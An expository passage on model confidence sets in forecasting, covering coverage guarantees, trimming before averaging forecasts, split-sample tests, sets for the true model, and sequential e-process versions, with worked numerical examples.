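Published descriptions of the procedure often overstate what it guarantees. Bernardi and Catania call the result the "Superior Set of Models" and describe its members as having equal predictive ability, but staying in the set does not show that a model is superior or equal to the others. In the earlier four-model example, the 90 per cent set from T_R contains A, B and C. C's average loss is 0.10 above A's, with a standard error of 0.05, so a 95 per cent interval for the true difference runs from just above 0 to 0.20. The best estimate is that C is 10 per cent worse than A, but the evidence was slightly too weak to exclude it.

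A model can be in the set and still forecast poorly. Suppose three inflation forecasts have root mean squared errors of 4.0, 4.1 and 6.0 percentage points over a decade in which inflation stayed close to 2 per cent. The first two may form the set, although forecasting 2 per cent every month would have beaten both. That constant forecast was not a candidate, and Hansen and colleagues point out that the procedure gives no information about models outside the list of candidates.

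### What the probabilities mean

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and B's average loss is 0.52 standard errors above A's, which gives B an MCS p-value of 0.60. This means that if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear in 60 per cent of records. It is not the probability that B is the better model, which a Bayesian analyst with no prior opinion about the gap would put at 0.30.

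The confidence level describes the procedure, not any single set it produces. Suppose two models are equally good and α is 0.25. With long records, the procedure returns both models 75 per cent of the time and only one of them 25 per cent of the time. A set is right only if it contains both models, so no particular set has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

When a 75 per cent set is smaller than the 90 per cent set from the same data, it is smaller because it has a lower stated probability of containing the best model, not because it contains more information.

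### Changing the list of candidates

Adding a good candidate can push other models out of the set, as happened to the Phillips curve forecast. A model can also return to the set when an unremarkable candidate is added. If the four-model example had only A, C and D as candidates, the procedure would drop D and then C, leaving only A in the 90 per cent set. Including B raises the critical value at the stage where C would be dropped, so C stays in.

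By contrast, a fifth model with an average loss of 0.85 and the same standard errors would lead A by three standard errors, and the procedure would eliminate all four original models.

Analysts should therefore fix the list of candidate models before they see the scores and publish it with the set. If someone later deleted B as uninteresting, an inconclusive comparison would look like a decisive win for A.

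### Choosing among the surviving models

The guarantee most directly supports dropping the eliminated models, because in long records the chance that any of the best models was eliminated is at most α. Bernardi and Catania compared 160 value-at-risk models on four regional stock indices. For the European and global indices, the procedure eliminated all 16 variants of the plain GARCH model, a standard and fairly simple description of changing volatility. An analyst of those markets has good reason to stop using these variants for value at risk, though the result applies only to the loss function and period studied.

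For the North American and Asia-Pacific indices, all 16 plain variants survived. Bernardi and Catania conclude that complicated models are not entirely justified there, which is the usual argument for keeping the survivor that is simplest or easiest to run. This rule is sensible when some candidates take much more effort to run than others, but short records let more simple models survive, so a simple model is most likely to qualify when the data contain the least evidence. The interval for the loss difference shows how much worse the chosen model could be. If C were the easiest to run in the four-model example, choosing it could mean up to about 20 per cent more loss than A, and the forecaster can weigh that against the effort saved.

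The forecaster could also wait for more data. If the true gap between A and C is 0.10, the record would have to be about 2.8 times as long for the test to have a 90 per cent chance of removing C. For a record of 168 months, that means waiting another 25 years. The guarantee holds only if the forecaster chooses the new length in advance.

### Why a good set can give a poor average

Many forecasters average the forecasts of the surviving models. Averaging often beats the best single model because some errors cancel out. But the coverage probability refers only to whether the set contains the best individual model, and a model's value in an average also depends on how its errors correlate with those of the others.

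Suppose two forecasts have errors that average zero. The better one has a mean squared error of 1, the worse one has v, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The mean squared error of their simple average is

(1 + v + 2ρ√v) / 4

With v = 1.5 and uncorrelated errors, the equal-weight average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.625. In a long record, the procedure would almost certainly eliminate the worse forecast. The set would then correctly contain only the better forecast, but that forecast has a mean squared error of 1, much worse than the average of both.

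The average beats the better forecast whenever v is below a limit that depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Averaging helps if v is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |

Economic forecasts tend to miss the same surprises, so their errors are often highly correlated and a weak model adds little to an average. Removing weak models before averaging, known as trimming, can then help. High correlation also makes inferior models easier to detect, so the procedure trims most effectively when trimming is most likely to be useful.

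Coverage also doesn't limit how many inferior models remain in the set. Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, used 20 models and 30 stocks to compute separate sets for different periods of market stress. They then averaged the surviving models' forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the value at risk. For comparison, they selected models with an existing test that pools all the periods. That test had too little power to remove the poor models, and the resulting average overstated the risk and was unstable over time.

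### Evidence from US economic forecasts

In *Model Confidence Sets and forecast combination*, Samuels and Sekkel (2017) proposed using the set to drop models before averaging the remaining forecasts, and reported significant gains in accuracy for US economic indicators. The working-paper version, *Forecasting with Many Models* (Samuels and Sekkel, 2013), uses 126 small models and data from 1959 to 2010. Each model predicts an indicator from that indicator's past values and one other economic or financial series.

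Samuels and Sekkel estimated each model on 40 quarters and scored its forecasts over the next 20. They applied the T_R procedure to those scores, averaged the surviving models' forecasts with equal weights, and moved the whole window forward one quarter at a time. They kept every model with an MCS p-value of at least 0.50, which amounts to a 50 per cent set. For comparison, they also averaged the 10 per cent of models with the lowest past errors. These are the mean squared errors one year ahead:

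| Indicator | All 126 models | Models in the 50% set | Best 10% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 4.50 | 3.01 | 3.80 |
| Industrial production | 26.08 | 22.32 | 22.12 |
| Employment | 2.57 | 2.19 | 2.02 |
| Housing starts | 468 | 373 | 361 |
| GDP price index | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.43 |

Trimming with the set reduced the error by 14 to 33 per cent. The simpler rule did better for three of the five indicators, so discarding weak models by any reasonable method produces much of the gain. Samuels and Sekkel prefer the set because its gains changed little over a wide range of cut-offs, while the simpler rule worked well only when it discarded most of the models.

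The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Samuels and Sekkel chose both cut-offs after seeing which ones worked best. The most accurate averages came from p-value cut-offs between 0.30 and 0.60, well above the usual 0.05 or 0.10. A cut-off of 0.01 gave almost the same forecasts as no trimming. The 20-quarter window also contains only five separate one-year spans, which is too few to rely on the stated coverage. The set therefore works here as a filter, and its confidence level has little meaning.

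The improvement also came mostly from the turbulent years before 1985, when trimming cut the error by 59 per cent for GDP and by between 19 and 29 per cent for the other indicators. In the much calmer economy from 1985 to mid-2007, it cut the error by 14 per cent for GDP and 2 per cent for the price index, and made the forecasts of housing starts slightly worse.

Samuels and Sekkel also computed model confidence sets for twelve forecasting methods, with and without trimming. Over the full period, the 90 per cent set includes the plain average of all 126 models for all five indicators, so we cannot conclude that trimming is better, despite these large reductions in error. For the years before 1985, the set excludes the plain average for GDP, industrial production and employment.

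### When averaging everything does as well

Samuels and Sekkel used simulations to study when trimming helps. They generated 50 predictors over 150 periods and varied how useful each one was. Trimming with the set made no difference when the predictors were independent and equally useful. When a few predictors carried nearly all the information, trimming reduced the error by 17 per cent in the more predictable of the two cases they tried, and by 31 per cent if the predictors also shared common factors.

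In another simulation, only ten of the 50 independent predictors were useful, and trimming reduced the error by at most 1 per cent, probably because each useful predictor explained too little on its own to be distinguished from the useless ones in a short record. Trimming therefore helps much only when the differences between the models are large and there is enough data to detect them.

The results of Bernardi and Catania for value at risk show a similar pattern. They compared the average of all 160 models with a weighted combination of the survivors, whose weights changed over time. One of their measures is the average amount by which losses exceeded the forecast on the days when they did so:

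| Stock index | Surviving models | Average excess, all 160 | Average excess, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 138 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| Asia-Pacific | 141 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Global | 73 | 0.466 | 0.406 |
| Europe | 53 | 0.568 | 0.533 |

The gains are negligible or small where most models survived, because the two combinations contain nearly the same forecasts. The larger gains are weak evidence for trimming, since the weights also changed. Bernardi and Catania also appear to have selected the survivors on the same 2,000 days they used to judge the result, which favours the survivors.

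In a study of birth rates, averaging only the models in the confidence set gave less accurate forecasts than averaging all the candidates. Shang and Booth (2020), in *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, used six models to forecast birth rates by the mother's age in 17 countries, up to 20 years ahead. They chose the 85 per cent set from forecasts for 1972 to 1991 and tested the averages on 1992 to 2011. The median error across the 20 horizons was 1.07 births per 100 women for the average over the set and 0.96 for the average of all six models, which was more accurate at every horizon. Two of the individual models, each with a median error of 1.00, also beat the average over the set.

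Shang and Booth note that the six models differed little in accuracy, which helps explain why equal weights did well. They attribute the set's poor result to its 85 per cent level and suggest that a higher confidence level would have selected more accurate models. As confidence levels are usually defined, however, a higher level keeps more models, so raising it would have brought the set's average closer to the average of all six.

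More recent work has not settled the question. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a 90 per cent set to choose models of Singapore's economic growth and found that combining strong models reduced errors further. This supports combining models but does not show that trimming beats averaging every candidate. *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (2025) argues that a plain average works badly when only a few candidates are good. It trims by grouping models with similar errors instead of testing them.

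By contrast, *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) compared ways of combining 90 forecasting methods for six stock indices, with the combining methods as the candidates. The simple average of all 90 was in the 75 per cent set for at least five of the six indices on each of five scoring rules. A forecaster who is unsure whether to trim can likewise enter the trimmed and untrimmed averages as candidates, provided that the trimming in each period uses only earlier data.

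## What else can "best" and "covered" mean, and does a weaker promise give a smaller set?

Hansen and colleagues guarantee that the set contains all the best models together. Some other statisticians offer a weaker guarantee, which lets them remove a candidate on less evidence. Others aim at a different target, such as the model that generated the data. The weaker guarantee can more than halve the size of the set when the inferior models are hard to detect, but it makes little difference when they are obviously worse.

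### Three kinds of coverage

Kim and Ramdas distinguish weak, pointwise and uniform coverage. Suppose that twenty models tie for best and that a procedure keeps each of them with probability 0.95, independently of the others:

| Coverage | Event that should have probability 0.95 | Probability with twenty ties |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least one best model is in the set | above 0.999 |
| Pointwise | a given best model is in the set | 0.95 |
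| Uniform | all the best models are in the set | 0.36 |

This procedure has pointwise coverage of 95 per cent, but it keeps all twenty best models in only about 36 per cent of records (0.95²⁰). The three guarantees differ only when models tie for best, because the three events are the same when there is a single best model.

The chance of keeping all twenty best models also depends on how their removals are related, although the procedure removes one of them on average in any case. That chance is 95 per cent if the procedure always removes either all twenty or none, and zero if it always removes exactly one.

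Uniform coverage makes inferior models harder to remove. In the independent case, the procedure could remove each tied model in only 0.26 per cent of records. The critical value of a one-sided test would then rise from 1.64 to 2.80 standard errors, and the record would have to be about 2.9 times as long for an inferior model's expected shortfall to reach it.

Weak coverage is enough for a forecaster who only wants the set to include at least one of the best models. A group that wants to know whether its own model could be the best needs pointwise coverage. An analyst who will discard every model outside the set and wants to be confident that none of them was among the best needs uniform coverage.

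Two models that make different forecasts rarely have exactly the same expected loss, but nearly tied models behave like tied ones in a record of realistic length. Suppose the expected losses of twenty models differ by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. Formally only one is the best, and all three guarantees apply to that model alone. A pointwise procedure will usually drop some of the twenty, even though the dropped models are not worse in any way that matters.

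### From the smallest mean to cross-validation

Statisticians studied this problem long before forecasters did, as a search for the largest or smallest of several means. Kim and Ramdas trace it back to Robert Bechhofer (1954) and Shanti Gupta (1956, 1965). Bechhofer's approach was to plan to collect enough data for the top scorer to be the best with a chosen probability. For example, suppose ten models have independent, normal losses and the best model leads the others by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Then 293 periods give the best model a 95 per cent chance of having the lowest average loss. The analyst has to assume a minimum gap and be able to collect that much data.

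Gupta took the record as given and returned a subset of the models instead. Applied to losses, his rule keeps every model whose average loss is within a fixed distance of the lowest. He set the distance so that the rule keeps the best model with the chosen probability even if all the models are equally good, which is the hardest case. For ten models and a probability of 95 per cent, the distance is 3.42 standard errors of one model's average loss.

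In the earlier four-model example, Gupta's distance at the 90 per cent level is 0.087, so the rule keeps A and B, with average losses of 1.00 and 1.03, and drops C, at 1.10. The T_R set also contained C, but the T_max set did not, so in this example the choice of test statistic affects the set as much as the choice of guarantee.

Gupta's method requires normal data. Andreas Futschik and Georg Pflug improved on it in 1995 with a two-stage procedure, but it still requires independent means and conditions on the distribution of the errors. The losses of competing forecasts are usually strongly correlated, so such methods can't be used in most comparisons.

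The name "model confidence set" also comes from this line of work. Hidetoshi Shimodaira used it in 1998 for a variant of Gupta's method that ranks models by their expected AIC. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this but note that his preferred set does not control the familywise error rate and that his normal approximation rules out comparing nested models.

The cross-validation method of Lei, described earlier, also gives pointwise coverage, and it allows correlated losses. It tests each candidate against all its rivals at once:

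1. For every observation in the scoring data, subtract each rival's loss from the candidate's loss.
2. Divide each average difference by its standard error. The largest ratio is the test statistic.
3. Subtract the averages from the differences and multiply each observation's differences by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, using the same draw for all rivals. Calculate the largest ratio again.
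4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest ratio exceeds the test statistic.

Using the same draw for all rivals preserves the correlation between them. Dividing by the standard error matters because some differences can vary much more than others. Two accurate regressions make almost the same forecasts, so the variance of their loss difference shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while the difference from a regression that lacks an important variable keeps varying. Without the division, the large variation in the second comparison would hide the more precise result of the first.

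The critical value of a test based on the largest of many ratios generally rises with the number of rivals. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by comparing each candidate with a weighted average of its rivals. The weights are calculated from the other observations and rise exponentially for rivals that did well on them. Kim and Ramdas point out that this method needs a carefully chosen weighting parameter and that its proofs assume bounded losses. In some of their simulations, the method wrongly removed a best model in about 7 per cent of records instead of the intended 5 per cent.

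### Testing against one rival

Kim and Ramdas reduce the problem to a single comparison. To test whether model C could be the best, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Split the record into two halves.
2. In one half, find C's strongest rival. This can be the other model with the lowest average loss, or the one whose lead over C is largest relative to the standard deviation of the loss difference.
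3. In the other half, average C's loss minus that rival's loss, and divide by the standard error.
4. Remove C if the ratio exceeds 1.64, the critical value for a one-sided 5 per cent t-test in a large sample.

The analyst repeats this for every candidate and keeps those that survive.

If C is one of the best models, its expected loss is no higher than that of any rival. The test therefore wrongly removes C in at most about 5 per cent of long records, whichever rival the analyst picked in step 2. A bad pick only makes the test less likely to remove an inferior model. The two halves must be separate because a rival chosen and tested on the same data would look better than it is.

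The test makes only one comparison per candidate, so the critical value is 1.64 whether the list has ten models or ten thousand. Kim and Ramdas call the test "dimension-agnostic" for this reason. It requires little more than a finite variance for each loss difference, and it allows losses that are almost perfectly correlated. But it assumes independent observations, so it is not directly suitable for overlapping twelve-month inflation forecasts.

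The disadvantage of splitting is that the final test uses only half the record. In the earlier benchmark example, adding 99 poor models cut the probability of detecting the one better competitor from 0.80 to 0.22. On half the record, that competitor's expected lead falls from 2.5 to 1.77 standard errors, and the split test detects it with probability 0.55 however many poor models are on the list, provided they are too poor for the analyst to mistake one for the strongest rival. Splitting therefore lowers the probability of detection when the list is short and raises it when the list is long.

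Two analysts who split the same record differently may also get different sets. To address this, Kim and Ramdas average the test statistic over ten random splits and find the critical value by resampling smaller parts of the data. This takes longer but usually detects inferior models more often.

They also prove that no test with the same guarantee can detect much smaller gaps. The smallest detectable gap is proportional to

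√(max(1, log τ) / n)

where τ is the number of rivals that could mislead the analyst in step 2. These are models that are close enough to the best to win one half by luck, but at least half as far behind it as the model under test. With 98 such rivals, log τ is about 4.6, so the gap must be about 2.1 times as large as when there are none.

### Comparison with the 2011 procedure

Kim and Ramdas compared the methods in simulations with 100 models and 1,000 observations. Each loss had a standard deviation of 1, and neighbouring models on the list had a correlation of 0.4. The table shows how often each method removed one particular inferior model at the 5 per cent level:

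| Expected losses | 2011 procedure | Zhang and colleagues | One split | Ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best model, the other 99 worse by 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.157 | 0.448 | 0.589 |
| Tested model worse by 0.1, the others spread evenly up to 0.9 behind | 0.054 | 0.437 | 0.506 | 0.728 |
| Three best models, tested model worse by 0.05, the other 96 worse by 10 | 0.354 | 0.480 | 0.250 | 0.370 |

The split columns show the version that adjusts for the standard deviation of the loss difference. In the last row the 2011 procedure does better than the single split, probably because it can discard the 96 clearly worse models and then use the whole record to compare the remaining four. The method of Zhang and colleagues has the highest figure in that row, but it also removes best models too often in that setting.

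When Kim and Ramdas made the tested model one of the best, the 2011 procedure never removed it in the first two settings and removed it in 2.4 per cent of records in the third. The split tests removed it in 2 to 5 per cent. The 2011 procedure is therefore more cautious than its stated level requires.

The comparison exaggerates how much uniform coverage enlarges the set, because Kim and Ramdas ran the R package MCS with its default statistic, the conservative T_max. They also cut the number of resamples to 100 to save time, which makes the p-values imprecise.

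With 100 models and 1,000 observations, the single-split test took about 0.01 seconds to run and the ten-split version about 11 seconds. The MCS package took 29 seconds with 100 resamples and 633 seconds with 5,000. Barde's faster algorithm, described earlier, would reduce the time for the 2011 procedure.

Kim and Ramdas also applied the methods to two classification competitions between students. The loss was 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. These are the average sizes of the 95 per cent sets:

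| Method | 2023: 44 models, 183 test cases | 2024: 39 models, 1,236 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Split test, 50 splits | 17.4 | 19.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| 2011 procedure | 43 | 37 |

The split test excluded more than half of the models in 2023, while the 2011 procedure excluded only one. Nobody knows which student's model was the best, so we can't check whether the smaller sets contained it.

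### What happens when models tie

Pointwise sets become unreliable for an analyst who wants all the best models. In another simulation, Kim and Ramdas again used 100 models and 1,000 observations, but made several models tie for best and the rest worse by a full standard deviation. The split test kept all the best models in 81 per cent of records with 5 ties, 71 per cent with 10 and 62 per cent with 20. The last figure is higher than the 36 per cent that independent removals would give, because almost all the candidates are compared with the same model on the same half of the record. If that model happens to do well there, several tied models are removed together. With 20 ties, the average set still contained 19 of the best models, as expected.

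The Bonferroni correction described earlier restores uniform coverage, but it is stricter than necessary if few models tie. With 100 models, each test would run at the 0.05 per cent level. Kim and Ramdas therefore first apply the split test to half of the record and count the surviving models, then apply it to the whole record with α divided by that count. If five models survive, each final test runs at the 1 per cent level. With 5 to 15 ties, this version kept all the best models in 95 to 97 per cent of records. The guarantee requires the number of tied models to grow more slowly than the square root of the record length.

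When the inferior models are a full standard deviation behind, uniform coverage costs almost nothing. With five ties, the average set has 4.95 models instead of 4.76. The cost appears when the inferior models are close to the best:

| Tied best models | Gap to the others | Average size, pointwise | All best kept, pointwise | Average size, uniform | All best kept, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
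| 5 | 0.12 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 91.0 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 33.3 | 0.72 | 81.7 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 32.8 | 0.62 | 75.5 | 0.985 |

The weaker guarantee cuts the size of the set by at least half in these cases. This is partly because the uniform version is too cautious here, keeping all the best models in at least 98.5 per cent of records when only 95 per cent is required.

Vatter and Nagler (2025), in *Throwing Vines at the Wall*, chose pointwise coverage because uniform coverage may produce unnecessarily large sets with many inferior models. They studied vine copulas, which describe how several variables depend on each other by combining relationships between pairs. The pairs are arranged in a sequence of trees, called the structure, and ten variables allow about 490 trillion structures. Vatter and Nagler drew structures at random, fitted each one to part of the data and applied the split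 test to the losses on the rest.

For regression problems, averaging the surviving models consistently predicted better than using a single one. This has some theoretical support. As the scoring data accumulate, the probability that the set contains any model much worse than the best tends to zero, and for many loss functions, averaging the models' forecasts never gives a higher loss than the models have on average. The guarantee covers only the structures that Vatter and Nagler drew, so a better one may exist among the trillions they did not try.

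### Sets for the true model

All these sets aim to contain the best models on the list, however poor the list is, but scientists often want to know which model generated the data. In *Post-Reduction Inference for Confidence Sets of Models*, Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025) follow the statistician David Cox in arguing that choosing arbitrarily among models that fit well is reasonable for prediction but misleading for scientific understanding, because different models give different explanations.

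Davide Ferrari and Yuhong Yang proposed such a set for linear regression in 2015, and extended it to other models with Chao Zheng in 2019. The analyst starts with a full model that contains every variable under consideration and compares each smaller model m with it:

Λ(m) = 2 × (log L(full) − log L(m))

The smaller model stays in the set if Λ(m) is below the critical value of a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters left out. If m omits three parameters and α is 0.05, the critical value is 7.81, so m stays in the set if its log-likelihood is less than 3.9 below that of the full model. Each test can use the full level α because only one model is true.

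This guarantee requires the full model to include every term that matters. The full model always stays in the set, which Lei criticizes because that model may fit noise. The set also stays large when data are plentiful, because a model that contains all the true terms plus some useless ones is still correct, so the test rejects it only by chance.

De Bortoli, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection confidence sets for time series models*, simulated series that depend on their own past and on outside variables. For one process with three true terms, the 95 per cent set contained about 135 models even with 10,000 observations. They therefore also report the "lower boundary models", the models in the set that have no smaller version also in the set. There were 1.1 of these on average.

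Their 95 per cent sets also contained the true model less than 95 per cent of the time in short records. The share was between 74 and 92 per cent with 250 observations, depending on the process, and between 78 and 94 per cent with 1,000. It reached 95 per cent only with 10,000 observations. The likelihood-ratio test rejects correct smaller models too often when data are limited, so a small set may give a false impression of certainty.

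De Bortoli and colleagues then applied the method to Italian electricity use from January 2019 to September 2023. They treated each hour of the day as a separate series and compared 28,672 models, built from past values, temperature, solar and wind generation, and calendar effects. The 95 per cent set had four models at 9 o'clock and 2,647 at 15 o'clock, but only four of those 2,647 were lower boundary models.

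At 16:00, the 99 per cent set contained neither the model with the lowest root mean squared error on new data nor the model selected by the BIC. The first model's low error may be partly luck, since the top scorer of 28,672 models is likely to have benefited from chance. For the three hours that De Bortoli and colleagues examined in detail, most models in the set forecast well, while many outside it forecast badly.

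A wrong model can also forecast better than the true one because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. Suppose that one variable has a true coefficient of 0.08, that the variable and the noise both have a variance of 1, and that the forecaster estimates the coefficient from the latest 100 observations. Leaving the variable out adds 0.0064 (the square of 0.08) to the expected squared error, but including it adds about 0.01 because the estimate is imprecise, so the smaller model forecasts better. A likelihood-ratio test on 1,000 observations would still exclude the smaller model from the 95 per cent set with a probability of about 0.72. A model confidence set in the sense of Hansen and colleagues, calculated from the forecast losses, would probably keep it.

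Battey and colleagues consider genetic studies with several thousand variables and a few hundred people or fewer. These studies have too many variables to fit a full model, so the analyst must first select a manageable number. A model built from the selected variables fits the same data unusually well, so tests that compare smaller models with it reject the true model too often. Splitting the data avoids this problem, as it does in the test of Kim and Ramdas. Battey and colleagues also develop tests that check whether a model is compatible with the data without comparing it to a larger one.

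Under this approach, the set is empty if no model with few variables fits the data. An empty set shows that the whole list is inadequate. The 2011 procedure always returns at least one model, and Battey and colleagues object that the models it returns may fit equally well or equally poorly.

Large sets of this kind can still give clear information about individual variables. In one cited example, two variables appear in 96 and 94 per cent of the models in the set. A third variable appears in 78 per cent of the models that lack the second, and only 1 per cent of all the models contain neither the second nor the third. One of those two is therefore probably needed, but the data do not show which.

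### Classes of models and near-best models

An analyst may care less about individual models than about types of model, for example whether a simple linear regression can match a random forest. *Model Class Selection* (Cecil and Mentch, 2025) builds a set of model classes, which should include each class that contains at least one model as good as any model in any class. The method fits a model from each class to one part of the data and compares the fitted models on the rest, using a t-type test like that of Kim and Ramdas. The coverage is pointwise.

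Exact ties are common here. In one simulation, each class contained the models that use a particular subset of six variables, only three of which mattered. Eight of the 63 classes include all three, and they tie for best because the best model in a larger class gives the useless variables no role.

The test evaluates each class using its fitted model. With 200 observations and weak signals, the sets of random forest classes excluded the smallest correct class in more than the intended 10 per cent of records, because the fitted forests were not close to the best possible ones. The test may therefore exclude a class simply because its models are hard to fit.

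Cecil and Mentch also added noise to four real data sets in which random forests had beaten linear models, and the test then rejected the linear class much less often. They take this as support for the view that simple models match complex ones when data are noisy. In regression, however, independent noise raises the expected squared error of every fixed model by the same amount, so it does not change the gap between the best linear model and the best forest. The linear class may stay in the set only because the noise makes that gap harder to detect.

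Another option is to define the target as all models within a chosen tolerance of the lowest expected loss, which avoids treating a negligible shortfall as a failure. Such a group is often called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, study it for nested regressions, where each model adds one variable to the previous one. The expected loss of the model with m variables, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

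m × σ²/n + the sum of the squared effects of the omitted variables

where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of observations. The squared effects measure how much of the outcome each variable explains after the earlier ones.

For example, suppose σ²/n is 0.01 and the squared effects of five variables are 0.5, 0.2, 0.012, 0.009 and 0.001. The models with one to five variables have expected losses of 0.232, 0.042, 0.040, 0.041 and 0.050. The best has three variables, but with a tolerance of 10 per cent the near-best set also includes the models with two and four. If the effects were not in decreasing order, the set could include a small model and a large one but none in between.

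Cui and Yang construct confidence sets for the near-best models, assuming normal errors, and prove that the number of these models gives a lower limit on how much averaging could help. In the example, the best weighted average of the five regressions has an expected loss of about 0.031, 23 per cent below that of the best single model. The potential gain is large when many variables have effects close to the noise level, but it is always less than half of the best single model's expected loss. An analyst would need the ideal weights to achieve all of this gain, and those weights depend on the unknown effects.

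## Does the guarantee survive when the set is recomputed as data arrive?

Hansen and colleagues' guarantee covers only a single analysis. An analyst who recomputes the set every month risks leaving out a best model each time.

Within a single run, the elimination procedure avoids accumulating errors because it carries out each test only if the previous one rejected. Across dates there is no such protection, since the analyst runs next month's test whatever this month's result was. Suppose two models are equally good and an analyst computes a 95 per cent set at equal intervals as the record grows. With long records, the errors accumulate like this:

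| Number of checks | Probability that at least one set drops a model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

If two models are equally good, the probability that at least one check excludes one of them tends to one as the checks continue. An analyst who waits for a set with a single model will therefore eventually get such a set.

Arnold and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 49 forecasters. In each period, the outcome equals the previous outcome plus a standard normal change, and each forecaster predicts it with a normal distribution. The forecasters combine seven biases with seven variances, and exactly one has no bias and the correct variance. The loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome.

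After an initial 50 periods, the simulations applied the 2011 procedure after every new outcome up to period 1,000 and permanently discarded any model it dropped. The 90 per cent set retained the best forecaster in only about 80 per cent of runs. Coverage was much worse in a second design, where the outcomes came from a mixture of two normal distributions. Repeated testing may not explain the whole shortfall, because the earliest tests compare 49 forecasters on little more than 50 periods, which is a short record for the bootstrap.

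### Coverage at all dates at once

Arnold and colleagues propose a sequential model confidence set, which is a sequence of sets, one per period, with the guarantee

P(in every period t = 1, 2, 3, …, the set contains all the best models) ≥ 1 − α.

The sequential guarantee covers all periods jointly. Ten years of monthly sets at the 90 per cent level gives 120 sets. If each set had only its own 90 per cent guarantee, 12 of them could be wrong on average. Under the sequential guarantee, the probability that any of the 120 is wrong is at most 10 per cent.

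The analyst can therefore look at the set as often as they like, stop for any reason, and choose which date to report after seeing the results. The guarantee also holds for records of any length, needs no bootstrap, and does not rely on the theorem about short records that Kim and Ramdas criticized.

### Three meanings of "best" over time

The sequential guarantee does not require stationary loss differences, so the best model may change. Arnold and colleagues use the expected loss difference in each period given everything known before that period. They define three targets:

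| Target | Which models qualify | Can it change? | Can it be empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in every period | those with the lowest expected loss in every single period | no | yes |
| Best on average at every date | those whose average expected loss since the start is the lowest at every date | no | yes |
| Best on average up to now | those whose average expected loss since the start is the lowest today | yes | no |

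These targets differ when a forecaster is ideal except on Sundays. Suppose its expected loss is 0.02 lower than its closest rival's each day from Monday to Saturday and 0.05 higher on Sunday. No forecaster is best in every period, so that target is empty, and a procedure designed for it can drop this forecaster without making an error. If the record starts on a Monday, the forecaster's total lead is 0.12 after Saturday and 0.07 after Sunday, so it is best on average at every date.

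If the record starts on a Sunday instead, the same forecaster trails on the first day, so it does not have the best average at every date. Its total lead becomes positive on Wednesday, and from then on it has the best average to date.

An average since the start can also lag well behind current performance. In another simulation by Arnold and colleagues, one forecaster has a constant bias of 0.6, another's bias shrinks over time, and a third's grows. The improving forecaster has the smallest bias from period 256 on, but it does not have the best average since the start until period 550. An analyst who wants to know which model is best today needs a different target. Li and Zheng (2025), in *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series*, aim instead to cover the model that performs best in the next period.

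### Evidence as a bet

To decide whether to exclude a model, Arnold and colleagues measure the evidence against hypotheses of the form "model i is no worse than model j". The measure is an e-process, which is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit. For the target of being best in every period, the wealth changes as follows:

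new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × d)

Here d is i's loss minus j's loss in the period. λ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. The evidence grows when i does worse than j and shrinks when i does better. If i is no worse than j, the expected value of d is zero or negative in every period, so the gambler cannot expect to make money.

If the hypothesis is true, the evidence therefore has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If the probability of reaching 10 were above 10 per cent, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 10 would have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible in a game without favourable bets. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. The limit covers the probability of ever reaching the threshold, so it holds for any number of checks.

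The stake must be small enough that the evidence never becomes negative, so the analyst needs a bound on the loss difference. Suppose the difference always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues' rule then allows stakes up to 1, and their default is half that, 0.5. If model i does worse than model j by 0.2 in every period, the evidence is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 each period. It is 9.85 after 24 periods and 10.83 after 25, so it passes 10, the threshold for a 90 per cent set, in the 25th period.

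The evidence grows more slowly when the difference varies. If the difference is 0.5 in 70 per cent of periods and −0.5 in the rest, the average is still 0.2, but the evidence typically takes about 33 periods to reach 10, because losing 25 per cent of the wealth more than cancels a gain of 25 per cent.

### From pairs of models to a set

With several candidates, the analyst first averages the evidence against model i over all its rivals. Because several models may be best, the analyst then replaces this value with the lowest average evidence in any group of candidates that includes model i. The procedure excludes the model once the adjusted evidence reaches 1/α.

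Suppose that four models have the following evidence against them, already averaged over rivals, and α is 0.10:

| Model | Evidence | Group with the lowest average | Adjusted evidence | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | A | 0.2 | yes |
| B | 4 | A, B | 2.1 | yes |
| C | 18 | A, B, C | 7.4 | yes |
| D | 90 | A, B, C, D | 28.05 | no |

Model C stays in the set even though its unadjusted evidence is above 10. An analyst can skip the second adjustment and exclude C if only one model can be best, or if it is enough to cover each best model separately.

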